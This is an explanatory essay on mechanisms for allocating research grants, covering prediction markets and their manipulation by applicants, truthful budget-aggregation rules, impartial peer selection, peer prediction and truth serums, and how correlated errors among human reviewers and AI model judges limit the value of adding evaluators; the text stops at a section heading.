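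Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* announced a trial closer to research funding. The AI safety startup planned to use conditional markets to choose projects for a student mentorship program, partly to find out whether a similar method could work for grants.

### What it costs to move a price

An applicant can try to win a grant by buying its own contracts. Suppose the funder sets b at $10,000 and supports any project priced above 60%. If a project's true chance of success is 50%, pushing the price from 50% to just over 60% costs the applicant about $200 on average and $2,200 at worst, which is little compared with a $100,000 grant. A trader who pushes the price back expects to gain the same $200, but must first read the proposal and work out that the price is wrong. In Optimism's trial, the fifth and sixth projects were less than 0.05 percentage points apart on the market's scale, so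 a tiny trade could have decided which got the grant.

Hanson has long argued that manipulators make prices more accurate by attracting informed traders who want to win their money. This seems to work well in large election markets. When researchers placed random bets in one during the 2000 US presidential campaign, prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

Smaller markets take longer to recover from price manipulation. In a field experiment published in 2025, two economists randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, which had around 10,000 active users at the time. The distortions shrank but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of forecasts were harder to manipulate. Manifold uses play money, which may make its prices easier to distort than those in real-money markets. But a market on one research proposal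 would probably have fewer traders than most of these did, and no outside forecasts.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage, even when nobody attempts it. In a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers made decisions with the help of market prices. They used the prices too little when manipulators were present, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to make worse decisions.

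*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways people who propose a project can raise its market price without making it more valuable, and concludes that a robust market needs human reviewers. A research funder might have reviewers remove weak or deceptive proposals before trading starts. The market would then help choose among the rest, but the funder would still need people it trusted to read every proposal.

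### AI forecasters

AI models could trade in markets that are too small to interest people. A human expert won't spend an afternoon on a proposal to earn an expected $200, but it might be worth using a model that can read the proposal for a few dollars. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with top human forecasters. In October 2025 the humans still led, with an error score of 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 (zero is perfect). The institute's trend line projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the best are probably now about as good as top human forecasters on questions about public events.

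Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), compared how well their system and human experts could predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on standard tests. On questions about language processing, the system was right 64% of the time, while the experts were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Making these predictions is easier than judging a grant, because both ideas have a clear goal and somebody can quickly measure the result.

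Inexpensive model forecasts should make manipulation harder, since traders can use them to spot distorted prices and profit from correcting them. But if most traders use similar models, the models may all share the same errors, and the price may tell the funder little more than one model's forecast would. Human traders could still contribute information that only the applicants or their colleagues have, which models lack unless someone provides it.

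Deep Funding, a scheme that Vitalik Buterin helped to design for Ethereum's software, uses models without requiring them to trade. Each competing model produces a proposed split of the credit for a piece of software among the components it relies on. A human jury then compares a random sample of the components in pairs, and the scheme gives the most influence to the models that best match the jury. Since nobody knows in advance which pairs the jury will get, a model has to do reasonably well on all the possible pairs.

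Suppose a juror says that component B contributed four times as much as component C. One model gave them 30% and 10% of the credit, and another gave them 20% each. The error is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios:

- first model: (ln 4 − ln 3)² ≈ 0.08
- second model: (ln 4 − ln 1)² ≈ 1.92

A research funder could do something similar with 500 proposals by having experts closely study 25 chosen at random, then using the models that best predict the experts' opinions to evaluate the rest. The funder doesn't have to make any grants at random, and the experts' opinions are available within weeks. But the models learn to imitate the experts, so if the experts overrate a fashionable line of research, the best model will too.

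### Long waits and people on the inside

It can take years to learn whether a research project succeeded, so a market on the outcome may tie up traders' money for a long time. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and their deposits in the market earn nothing, a contract that pays in ten years is worth only about two-thirds of its expected payout today. When a contract pays $1 for a success that has a 60% chance, traders gain only by buying it below about 41 cents or betting against it above about 73 cents. Any price between those figures could persist even if every trader knew the true chance. Paying interest on deposits would narrow the range, but the funder would also need traders willing to lock up their money for that long.

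In a debate that Hanson discusses in *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Paul Hewitt questioned whether any market could accurately forecast outcomes 20 years ahead. A funder could choose an earlier measure, such as citations after two years, but would then be selecting research for its expected citations. Some proposed markets settle without anyone ever learning the true answer, which creates other incentive problems.

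Grants also differ from elections because the researchers on a project can often make it fail by delaying it or leaving, while a single trader can hardly ever swing a national election. If b is $10,000, a team member who pushes the price from 50% to 5% will collect about $6,400 if the project fails. With the random remedy and payoffs multiplied by 20, that becomes about $128,000. The team member can also wait to learn whether the bets count before deciding whether to sabotage the work.

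Researchers who bet on their own project's success have an incentive to meet the stated goal by whatever means the rules allow. The funder can forbid a project's staff from trading, but friends can trade for them. A ban that worked would also exclude from the market the people who know most about how the research is going.

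## Rules that reward honest reporting

Under every rule described so far, somebody can gain by misreporting. A recommender in the S-process can understate the value of a project that someone else will pay for, and an applicant can buy contracts in their own proposal. Other rules make honesty always an evaluator's best choice, but they rely on assumptions about what the evaluator wants.

Suppose X, Y and Z have to divide a budget between two projects, and want the first to get 90%, 50% and 20% of it respectively. The mean is 53%, but X can raise it to 57% by reporting 100%, and Z can lower it to 47% by reporting zero. The median is 50%, and neither X nor Z can move it closer to the share they want. X could report anything above 50% without changing the median, and a report below 50% would move it further from 90%. Y already gets the 50% split they want.

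Taking the median rewards honest reporting if each evaluator wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. It fails if X thinks the first project is useless with less than 80% of the budget. X would then rather waste 20% on it than 50%, and can bring the median down to 20% by reporting 20%.

The plain median can also ignore a minority of evaluators. If X and Y want to give everything to the first project and Z wants to give it nothing, the first project gets everything. A funder can prevent this by adding imaginary votes, called phantoms. With three evaluators, it would add four phantoms at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% and take the median of all seven votes. The first project then gets 67%, in proportion to its support, and the result in the opening example is still 50%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) shows that for two projects, the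 median with evenly spaced phantoms is the only rule that gives evaluators an incentive to report honestly, is proportional in this way, treats all evaluators alike and never makes the result jump suddenly when votes change slightly.

### Making the medians add up

With three or more projects, the medians usually don't add up to the budget. In the $150,000 example, each evaluator's ideal division is the one they would choose with sole control of the money:

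| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's ideal | $118,000 | $0 | $32,000 | $150,000 |
| Y's ideal | $72,000 | $0 | $78,000 | $150,000 |
| Z's ideal | $17,000 | $133,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Median | $72,000 | $0 | $32,000 | $104,000 |

The medians leave $46,000 unspent. With other reports they can exceed the budget, as in an example from Freeman and colleagues where they total 110% of it. Optimism scaled its medians to fit the pool, but scaling brings back the incentive to lie. Here, scaling would give A $104,000 and C $46,000. If X instead asks for $131,000 for A and $19,000 for C, the medians become $72,000 and $19,000. Scaling them up gives A about $119,000 and C $31,000, which is very close to X's ideal division.

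Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by letting the phantoms move:

1. For each project, add one more phantom than there are evaluators, with every phantom at zero. All the medians are then zero.
2. Raise the phantoms, keeping them evenly spaced, with the lowest staying at zero.
3. Stop when the medians add up to the budget.

| Phantoms (thousands of dollars) | Median for A | Median for B | Median for C | Total |
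|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 92 |
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 30 | 32 | 122 |
| 0, 39, 78, 117 | 72 | 39 | 39 | 150 |

In the last row, the seven votes for A are 0, 17, 39, 72, 78, 117 and 118, so the median is 72. B gets $39,000. It got $6,000 when the funder averaged the evaluators' curves and $50,000 when the evaluators took equal turns.

X's trick no longer works. If X asks for $131,000 and $19,000, the result stays the same. More generally, if the phantoms stay still, a false report can only move the medians away from the liar's ideal. The phantoms then have to move until the total is right again. This may bring the result back toward that ideal, but never by more than the lie moved it away. Distance here is the sum of the dollar differences across all the projects.

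This version is called the independent markets rule because its results match the prices in separate markets, one for each project. In another version, the phantoms rise from zero to the full budget one at a time. Economists call that version utilitarian because it minimizes the total distance between the division and the evaluators' ideals. In this example, the two versions give the same division.

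### A proposal for Optimism

In *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) recommended the utilitarian version to Optimism. By their analysis, none of the rules from Optimism's first four rounds was strategy-proof, whether it used square roots, means or medians. When they simulated manipulation on simplified round 4 data, a briber had to change more of the votes under the utilitarian rule to increase a project's funding, and a single voter who put nearly everything on one project moved the result less.

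The rule did less well at finding the right answer. Briman and colleagues tested this by simulating voters whose ballots were half shared opinion and half random noise, then measuring how closely each rule recovered the shared opinion. The utilitarian rule came third, unsurprisingly behind the mean and the square-root rule, since averaging cancels random noise well. The differences from the median rules were mostly small, and they acknowledge that the practical gains may be modest. They did not model deals that voters make before the vote. Optimism does not seem to have tried the rule before pausing the program.

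### What these rules give up

The utilitarian rule can ignore a large minority. If 100 evaluators want to give everything to one project and 99 want to give everything to another, the second project gets nothing. Independent markets would split the money almost evenly, but protecting minorities reduces the total overlap between what evaluators want and what they get.

In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) calculated how large this loss can be. Suppose three of nine evaluators want to give the whole budget to project A, and the other six each want to give it all to a project nobody else chose. The utilitarian rule gives everything to A, so three evaluators get all they wanted and six get nothing, for a total score of 3. A proportional rule gives A a third of the budget and each of the other projects a ninth, which scores 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 = 1.67.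 With 100 evaluators, the utilitarian total can be more than five times the proportional one. Cembrano and colleagues also designed UtilProp, a truthful and proportional rule whose total is always at least as high as that of any other known rule with both properties.

Even proportional rules give little weight to how strongly an evaluator feels. In the $150,000 example, B gets $39,000 whether Z wants $133,000 for it or the entire budget. If one of two evaluators wants to give everything to the first of two projects and the other wants an even split, the average gives the first project 75%. Evenly spaced phantoms give it 50%, which is 25 percentage points lower. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), no truthful rule for two projects can guarantee a smaller gap from the average. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget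 Aggregation*, found truthful rules for three or more projects that don't use moving phantoms, but these offer no better guarantee of fairness. A funder who hopes that one specialist will spot a neglected project may therefore prefer the S-process, even though recommenders can manipulate it.

The independent markets rule can also choose a division that every evaluator would agree to change. If one evaluator wants to split the budget 80/20/0 and another wants 80/0/20, the rule returns 60/20/20, although both would prefer 80/10/10. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that when evaluators measure distance this way, no rule for three or more projects can always be truthful and proportional and also avoid such results.

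The two evaluators could agree to report 80/10/10 and get it, which would hurt nobody, but other pacts do hurt people. Under the utilitarian rule, X and Y could both report $95,000 for A and $55,000 for C. As a majority with identical reports, they would get that allocation, and B's grant would fall from $39,000 to nothing. Both would end up closer to their ideals, and neither could get any closer by secretly breaking the pact, so they wouldn't need to trust each other. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) describes a different rule, which charges participants for the effect of their reports on others. Groups can manipulate that rule too, but some member always has a reason to break the agreement.

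Finally, evaluators may do better by reporting dishonestly if they don't measure closeness by dollar differences. Brandt and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks three countries should get 10%, 40% and 50% of the time at a conference. By the dollar-difference measure, this person should be fairly happy with 0%, 45% and 55%, even though the first country would get no time to speak.

X has a similar problem. If X asks for $105,000 for A and $45,000 for C, independent markets gives A $70,000, B $35,000 and C $45,000. Compared with the honest result, this division is further from X's ideal by total distance but worth about 1% more by X's original curves. The distance measure treats an extra dollar for C as being as bad as an extra dollar for B, while X still sees some value in C and none in B. The gain is small, and X would need a good idea of the other reports to find it. Brandt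 and colleagues recommend another rule for evaluators who judge a division by whichever project gets the smallest fraction of what they wanted. Under that rule, even groups cannot gain by lying. To choose between the two rules, a funder would have to know which kind of evaluators it had.

### Evaluators who are also applicants

A truthful rule gets evaluators to report their true preferences. But an evaluator who is also an applicant may truly want their own project to get all the money, and reporting that doesn't help the funder. The usual remedy is to recuse evaluators from judging their own projects or those of people close to them, though they can still mark down a rival's project.

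Suppose P, Q, R and S compete for two grants and score each other's proposals. Honest scores would average 8, 7, 6 and 5 respectively, so P and Q should win. But if R gives Q a 1 instead of a 7, Q's average drops to 5 and R takes the second grant.

*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines a rule as impartial if the scores people give to others cannot affect their own chance of selection. One way to achieve this is to put P and Q in one group and R and S in another, have each group score the other's proposals, and give one grant to each group. R's scores then only help decide between P and Q. But P and Q can't both win, so R gets a grant and Q doesn't, even when everyone scores honestly. If the funder forms the groups at random, the two best proposals end up in the same group a third of the time.

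*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes such partition rules as a popular solution. One of them, Dollar Partition, reduces the loss by letting the number of grants vary between groups. Each applicant divides one point among the proposals outside their own group, and each group gets grants in proportion to the points it receives. Because every applicant gives exactly one point to other groups, nobody can increase their own group's share. This helps only if there are at least three groups.

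Impartial rules don't stop R from favoring a friend in the other group. The funder can put collaborators in the same group, where they won't review each other, but in a small field almost everyone may be connected through other collaborators. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) describes a similar difficulty at academic conferences, where a reviewer may have submitted several papers and each paper may have several authors who also review.

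Impartiality also gives R no reason to read P's and Q's proposals carefully. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed a scheme that addresses this, in which applicants for telescope time review one another and have a better chance of getting it if their reviews agree with other people's. The US National Science Foundation later used the idea in its Sensors and Sensing Systems program. According to *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013), the program's rule is deliberately not impartial, because agreement with other reviewers affects an applicant's own chances.

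The program shows that a public funder was willing to have applicants review proposals, but agreement among them is weak evidence that they chose well. An applicant who thinks a proposal deserves a 9 but expects everyone else to give it a 5 has a reason to report a score closer to 5. *Optimal Impartial Selection* suggests choosing the winners with an impartial rule and rewarding good reviews separately, using a more sophisticated comparison between reviewers.

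### Paying for judgments nobody can check

A funder may never find out whether a finished project changed the direction of a field. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of paying for honest answers to such questions. Paying people just for agreeing with each other doesn't work well. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture will label it only "lynx", because the person they are paid to match probably won't know the species.

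Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses one evaluator's answer to predict another's. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and evaluators like 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If evaluator Y likes a proposal, it has an 80% chance of being good, so the chance that evaluator Z also likes it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If Y dislikes it, the chance that Z likes it is 32%. The funder asks Y only for a verdict, converts it into a forecast of 68% or 32%, and pays Y $100 minus $100 times the squared error of the forecast.

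| What the evaluators do | Y's average payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | $78 |
| Y reports the opposite, Z is honest | $65 |
| Both always say "like" | $90 |
| Y always says "dislike", Z always says "like" | $54 |

Y does best by being honest if Z is honest. But if Z says "like" every time, Y does best by doing the same, and both then earn more than they would by being honest. Game theorists call each of these patterns an equilibrium, because neither person can gain by changing strategy alone. In the second, the funder learns nothing about the proposals, and the evaluators don't have to read them.

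The method also requires the funder to know how often evaluators like good and bad proposals, and Y's opinion must help predict Z's. A scheme can easily lose this connection by accident. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which used language models for research in economic theory, an automated reviewer rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grades because the scheme's score was unrelated to what the grader had seen.

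Lehmann's analysis also assumes that evaluators don't care what the funder does with their answers. Here honesty is worth only $13 more to Y than lying, which won't matter much if Y's friends stand to gain a $50,000 grant.

### Prelec's truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the funder to know beforehand what evaluators believe. Each evaluator answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than evaluators predicted.

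Suppose 30% of evaluators say that a project changed its field, but the typical prediction was that 15% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 points. The opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 because it was less common than predicted, so a minority answer can outscore the majority's. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others think it is, so they should expect their true opinion to be more common than predicted.

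The original version needs many respondents, although later versions work with two or three. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, but data on real forecasters show that starting beliefs often differ a lot. As with peer prediction, people who coordinate on false answers can sometimes earn at least as much as people who answer honestly.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replaced the unknown truth with the market's final forecast. Evaluators report one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report there is a small chance that the market closes. If the previous forecast was p, an evaluator changes it to q, and the final forecast is r, that evaluator earns:

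payment = b × [r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

This is the formula for a subsidized prediction market, but with the final forecast in place of the event. Suppose b is $1,000, the forecast stands at 50%, and it eventually finishes at 80%:

- An evaluator who moved it to 70% earns 1,000 × (0.8 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.6) ≈ $167.
- Moving it to 80% would have earned $193.
- Moving it to 95% would have earned only $53.

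The last few evaluators get a flat fee instead, because they could sway the final forecast. Everyone else's report is followed by several others that contain information they don't have, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. If the funder wants about 20 people to earn scored payments and five to get the flat fee, it should give the market a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each report.

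Repeating the previous forecast makes p and q equal and earns nothing, so the equilibrium in which everyone says the same thing is no longer attractive. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if evaluators are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have information that is independent given the true answer. Under the same assumptions, later evaluators can also work out from each earlier forecast alone what the evaluator who made it knew.

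Real evaluators may not manage that. If Z learns something important and moves the forecast from 50% to 90%, but later evaluators don't understand why and move it back to 50%, Z loses $511 even if Z was right. An expert with unusual knowledge would therefore need a chance to explain it. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a related system for scientific questions, in which gains and losses also depend on the information collected rather than the truth.

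### Tests with real people

In the best-known test of peer prediction, Gao and colleagues (2014) had people recruited online play a simple version repeatedly, showing them the possible payments. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and people who received a fixed payment were more honest. However, the task took no effort, so there was little reason to pay people for anything beyond submitting a report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody had told the players about the honest equilibrium, whereas a real survey organizer would want to tell them.

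Tests of the truth serum look better, but most of them didn't really test it, because the researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most without explaining how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When people were promised that honesty would pay, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another study, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the promise reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

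The promise might have worked just as well with no scoring behind it. It can also be untrue, since honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest too and the theory's assumptions hold. Expert evaluators might work this out after many rounds. A better test of the serum left out the promise and showed people their scores as they went along. Participants gradually claimed to recognize fewer made-up names, which suggests that the scoring itself had some effect.

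Karger and colleagues tested a simpler method with 1,284 people. One group earned more for accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate team of highly skilled forecasters. This group's forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no such incentive, and almost as accurate as those of people whose pay depended on what happened. But participants had been told that the team was proficient, so they had good reason to expect its forecasts to be accurate. Evaluators predicting each other's opinions on an unanswerable question would have less reason to expect those opinions to be accurate.

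Baillon and colleagues ran another experiment in which people guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do extra work to get clues. People who bet on what others would guess did more of this work than people on fixed pay, but less than people who bet on the correct answer. This is encouraging for funders, because careful evaluation takes effort. However, a separate study found that a very similar betting method made people no more truthful than just asking them.

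Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for practical use, mainly because most participants can't understand how their answers affect their pay. When a funder can check even a few answers, Lehmann prefers scoring them against the truth. For example, the funder could collect forecasts about ten studies, pick one at random to replicate, and pay ten times the usual reward for accuracy on that one. Evaluators would then have a reason to be honest about all ten, whatever they expected other evaluators to say.

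## When evaluators make the same mistakes

Honest evaluators can still make the same mistakes. If X, Y and Z all trained in the same laboratory, they may all overrate the kind of work it does, and rewarding honesty won't change that. Error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which evaluators err in the same direction on the same project. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones.

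### How many independent opinions a group contains

Suppose n evaluators estimate a project's value. Each has an error variance of σ² (the square of the typical error), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by n²:

- variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]
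- variance with m independent evaluators = σ²/m
- the two are equal when m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This m is the effective number of evaluators. When ρ is 0.3, twelve evaluators are worth 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation adding evaluators can never raise m above about 3.3.

| Error correlation | 3 evaluators | 12 evaluators | 40 evaluators | Upper limit |
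|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The same variance equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The first term is shared bias, which stays the same however many evaluators the funder asks, and the second is noise, which shrinks as the group grows. If one evaluator's typical error is 10 points and ρ is 0.3, averaging twelve evaluators reduces the typical error to 6.0 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 5.5.

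Some shared bias is harmless. If every evaluator scores every project two points too high, the ranking doesn't change. Shared errors do damage when they favor one kind of project over another, such as familiar work over novel work.

### How often reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement about quality, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

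But those applications had all been good enough to win funding eventually, and reviewers find it harder to agree on the order of similar proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee measured this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Across all 72, the reliability of a single review was about 0.4, meaning differences between applications accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. For the top-scoring applications alone, some estimates of reliability fell to zero.

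The largest recent study suggests that reliability is low but not zero. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-review reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they used 3 to 5 on average. Training harsh or lenient reviewers would barely help, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

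Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union program, though scores there were generally high, which left reviewers less room to differ. Reviewers also recognize bad proposals more easily than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgment on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

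### Whether scores predict results

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH-funded grants, in which grants that scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. However, a reanalysis of the same data, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found that nearly all of the scores' predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, where funding cutoffs usually fall, a more productive grant had a better score than a less productive one only about 54% of the time.

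Both analyses cover only grants that won funding, so they can't show how the rejected applications would have done. They also measure success largely by publications and citations. Reviewers and the people who cite papers belong to the same field, so if the whole field undervalues an idea, the low scores reviewers gave it will appear to have been correct.

### Low agreement can hide a shared bias

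Reviewers who disagree this much can still make the same mistakes. When their scores do agree, it can be because they recognize the same merit or because they share the same bias, and a measure of agreement doesn't separate the two.

Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.24, near the middle of the Norwegian range. In one field, real merit accounts for 24% of the variation in scores and individual noise for the other 76%. In another, merit accounts for only 12%, a shared preference for conventional work accounts for another 12%, and noise is again 76%. The reviewers' scores look equally noisy in both fields, but their averages differ in accuracy:

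| Correlation with real merit | No shared bias | Half of agreement is bias |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Average of five | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Average of very many | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the second field, hiring more reviewers would make the decisions more consistent and the funder more confident, but the average could never exceed 0.71.

There is evidence that reviewers share biases. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a review of 105 studies that described bias against innovative work as the clearest documented effect of grant peer review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) revisits a 1994 Swedish fellowship competition in which women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive similar scores. Averaging the reviewers' scores would have preserved that gap, however much they disagreed about individual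 applicants.

### What correlation does to each rule

Averaging evaluators' judgments is less accurate when their errors are correlated. Taking the median has the same problem, because an error that most evaluators share also affects the middle judgment. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other can reward the errors they share.

In the S-process, like-minded recommenders also direct a larger share of the money. Suppose a fourth recommender, W, joins X, Y and Z and has the same curves as X. With equal turns, each now directs $37,500 of the $150,000. X and W both give everything to A, so A's grant rises from $50,000 to $75,000, while B and C drop to $37,500 each. W's support is new evidence for A if W studied it separately, but if W got the opinion from X, the extra $25,000 goes to A without any new evidence.

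A funder who follows the most enthusiastic evaluator of a project will probably overrate it. If 12 evaluators estimate one project with independent errors of one standard deviation, their errors average zero, but the largest of the 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations. Correlated errors make the average estimate less accurate, but they reduce this overestimate because the evaluators' estimates are closer together. If the errors have correlation ρ, the largest averages 1.63 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations, which is about 1.4 when ρ is 0.3.

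The same thing happens when one evaluator chooses among projects. The evaluator's favorite of 12 equally good projects will look 1.6 standard deviations better than it is, whatever other evaluators think. A funder can correct for this by discounting high scores. If real differences between projects explain a quarter of the variation in a reviewer's scores, a project scored eight points above average is probably about two points better than average.

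Some funders use a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. To test whether a lone enthusiast knows something that is lost in the average, Wang applied several selection rules to 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, and compared the later citations of the papers each rule chose. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. Choosing papers with one unusually strong supporter did about as well as the lottery, and 7.75 points worse than choosing by average score.

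This is indirect evidence against the S-process's preference for projects with one strong supporter. The conference reviewers were scoring papers rather than deciding where to use a scarce vote, and S-process recommenders can investigate a project for weeks. Wang also measured average citations, while funders who back projects with one strong supporter hope for rare breakthroughs. At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, program directors favor proposals that divide reviewers, and their projects have not performed significantly worse in the short term.

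Under quadratic funding, donors can copy each other. Suppose half of all projects are good, and donors privately like 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. They decide one at a time, and each can see who has already given. If the first two donate, a third who dislikes the project should still think it has an 80% chance of being good, because two favorable opinions outweigh one unfavorable one. The third donor therefore gives too, as does everyone after that, whatever they privately think. Economists call this an information cascade. Matching funds keep growing, but only the first two donors have added information, and there is a 4% chance that both will like a bad project. Discounts for donors who belong to the same group don't correct for copying among strangers.

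Traders can copy prices in the same way. Unlike a donor, a trader who notices that everyone else is wrong can make money by betting against them. The trader wins if the project's results settle the bet, but loses if it is settled by a panel that shares the other traders' bias.

### Overlap between the fund's tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results offer a rough view of how often different groups of recommenders support the same work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 recommendations and showed how much of each came from the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. Leaving out the Synthetic Mean Recommender when counting tracks gives:

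| Tracks that contributed | Recommendations | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33 | $5.5 million |
| Two | 46 | $24.6 million |
| Three | 9 | $4.3 million |

More than half of the projects, which received 84% of the money, had support from at least two tracks. The Main and Freedom tracks made up 37 of the 46 pairs. In seven of the 46, the overlap was slight, with the smaller contribution under $10,000.

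These numbers probably understate how much the recommenders agreed. S-process recommenders tend to skip projects that others have already funded. In the running example, Y liked A but gave it nothing, so anyone who saw only the grants would think only X liked it. Because recommenders also crossed tracks in 2025, one track could fully fund a project before another had spent anything on it. A project with money from only one track may also have had several supporters within that track.

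The table can't show whether the recommenders were making the same mistakes. Two tracks might both fund a project because it is good, or because their members read the same blogs. To tell these explanations apart, the fund would need to know how the projects turned out, including some it rejected.

### Errors shared by AI models

Some funders have begun using AI models as evaluators. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses them to pick out weak proposals for rejection, with a quick human check. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized models on 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. If the average human score is correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals between 57% and 61%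 of the time. The models had to run offline and saw only two sections of each application, so today's leading models might do better.

Thelwall and colleagues averaged ten runs of the model with slightly different instructions. Averaging removes much of the model's random variation but leaves any mistake it makes consistently, just as it would if the funder asked the same reviewer ten times.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, which would have happened less than once if their errors were independent. On a second set of questions,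 the majority of the nine was right 78% of the time, and the best single model 84%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

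More accurate models seem to share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which also found higher correlation between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers helped little in this test, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

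These tests all had answer keys, and research proposals don't. The correlation could be lower for proposals, but funders would have trouble finding out.

Shared errors also affect researchers who apply to several funders. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.03%. If they all screen with the same model and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is 20%.

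### Judging first and talking later

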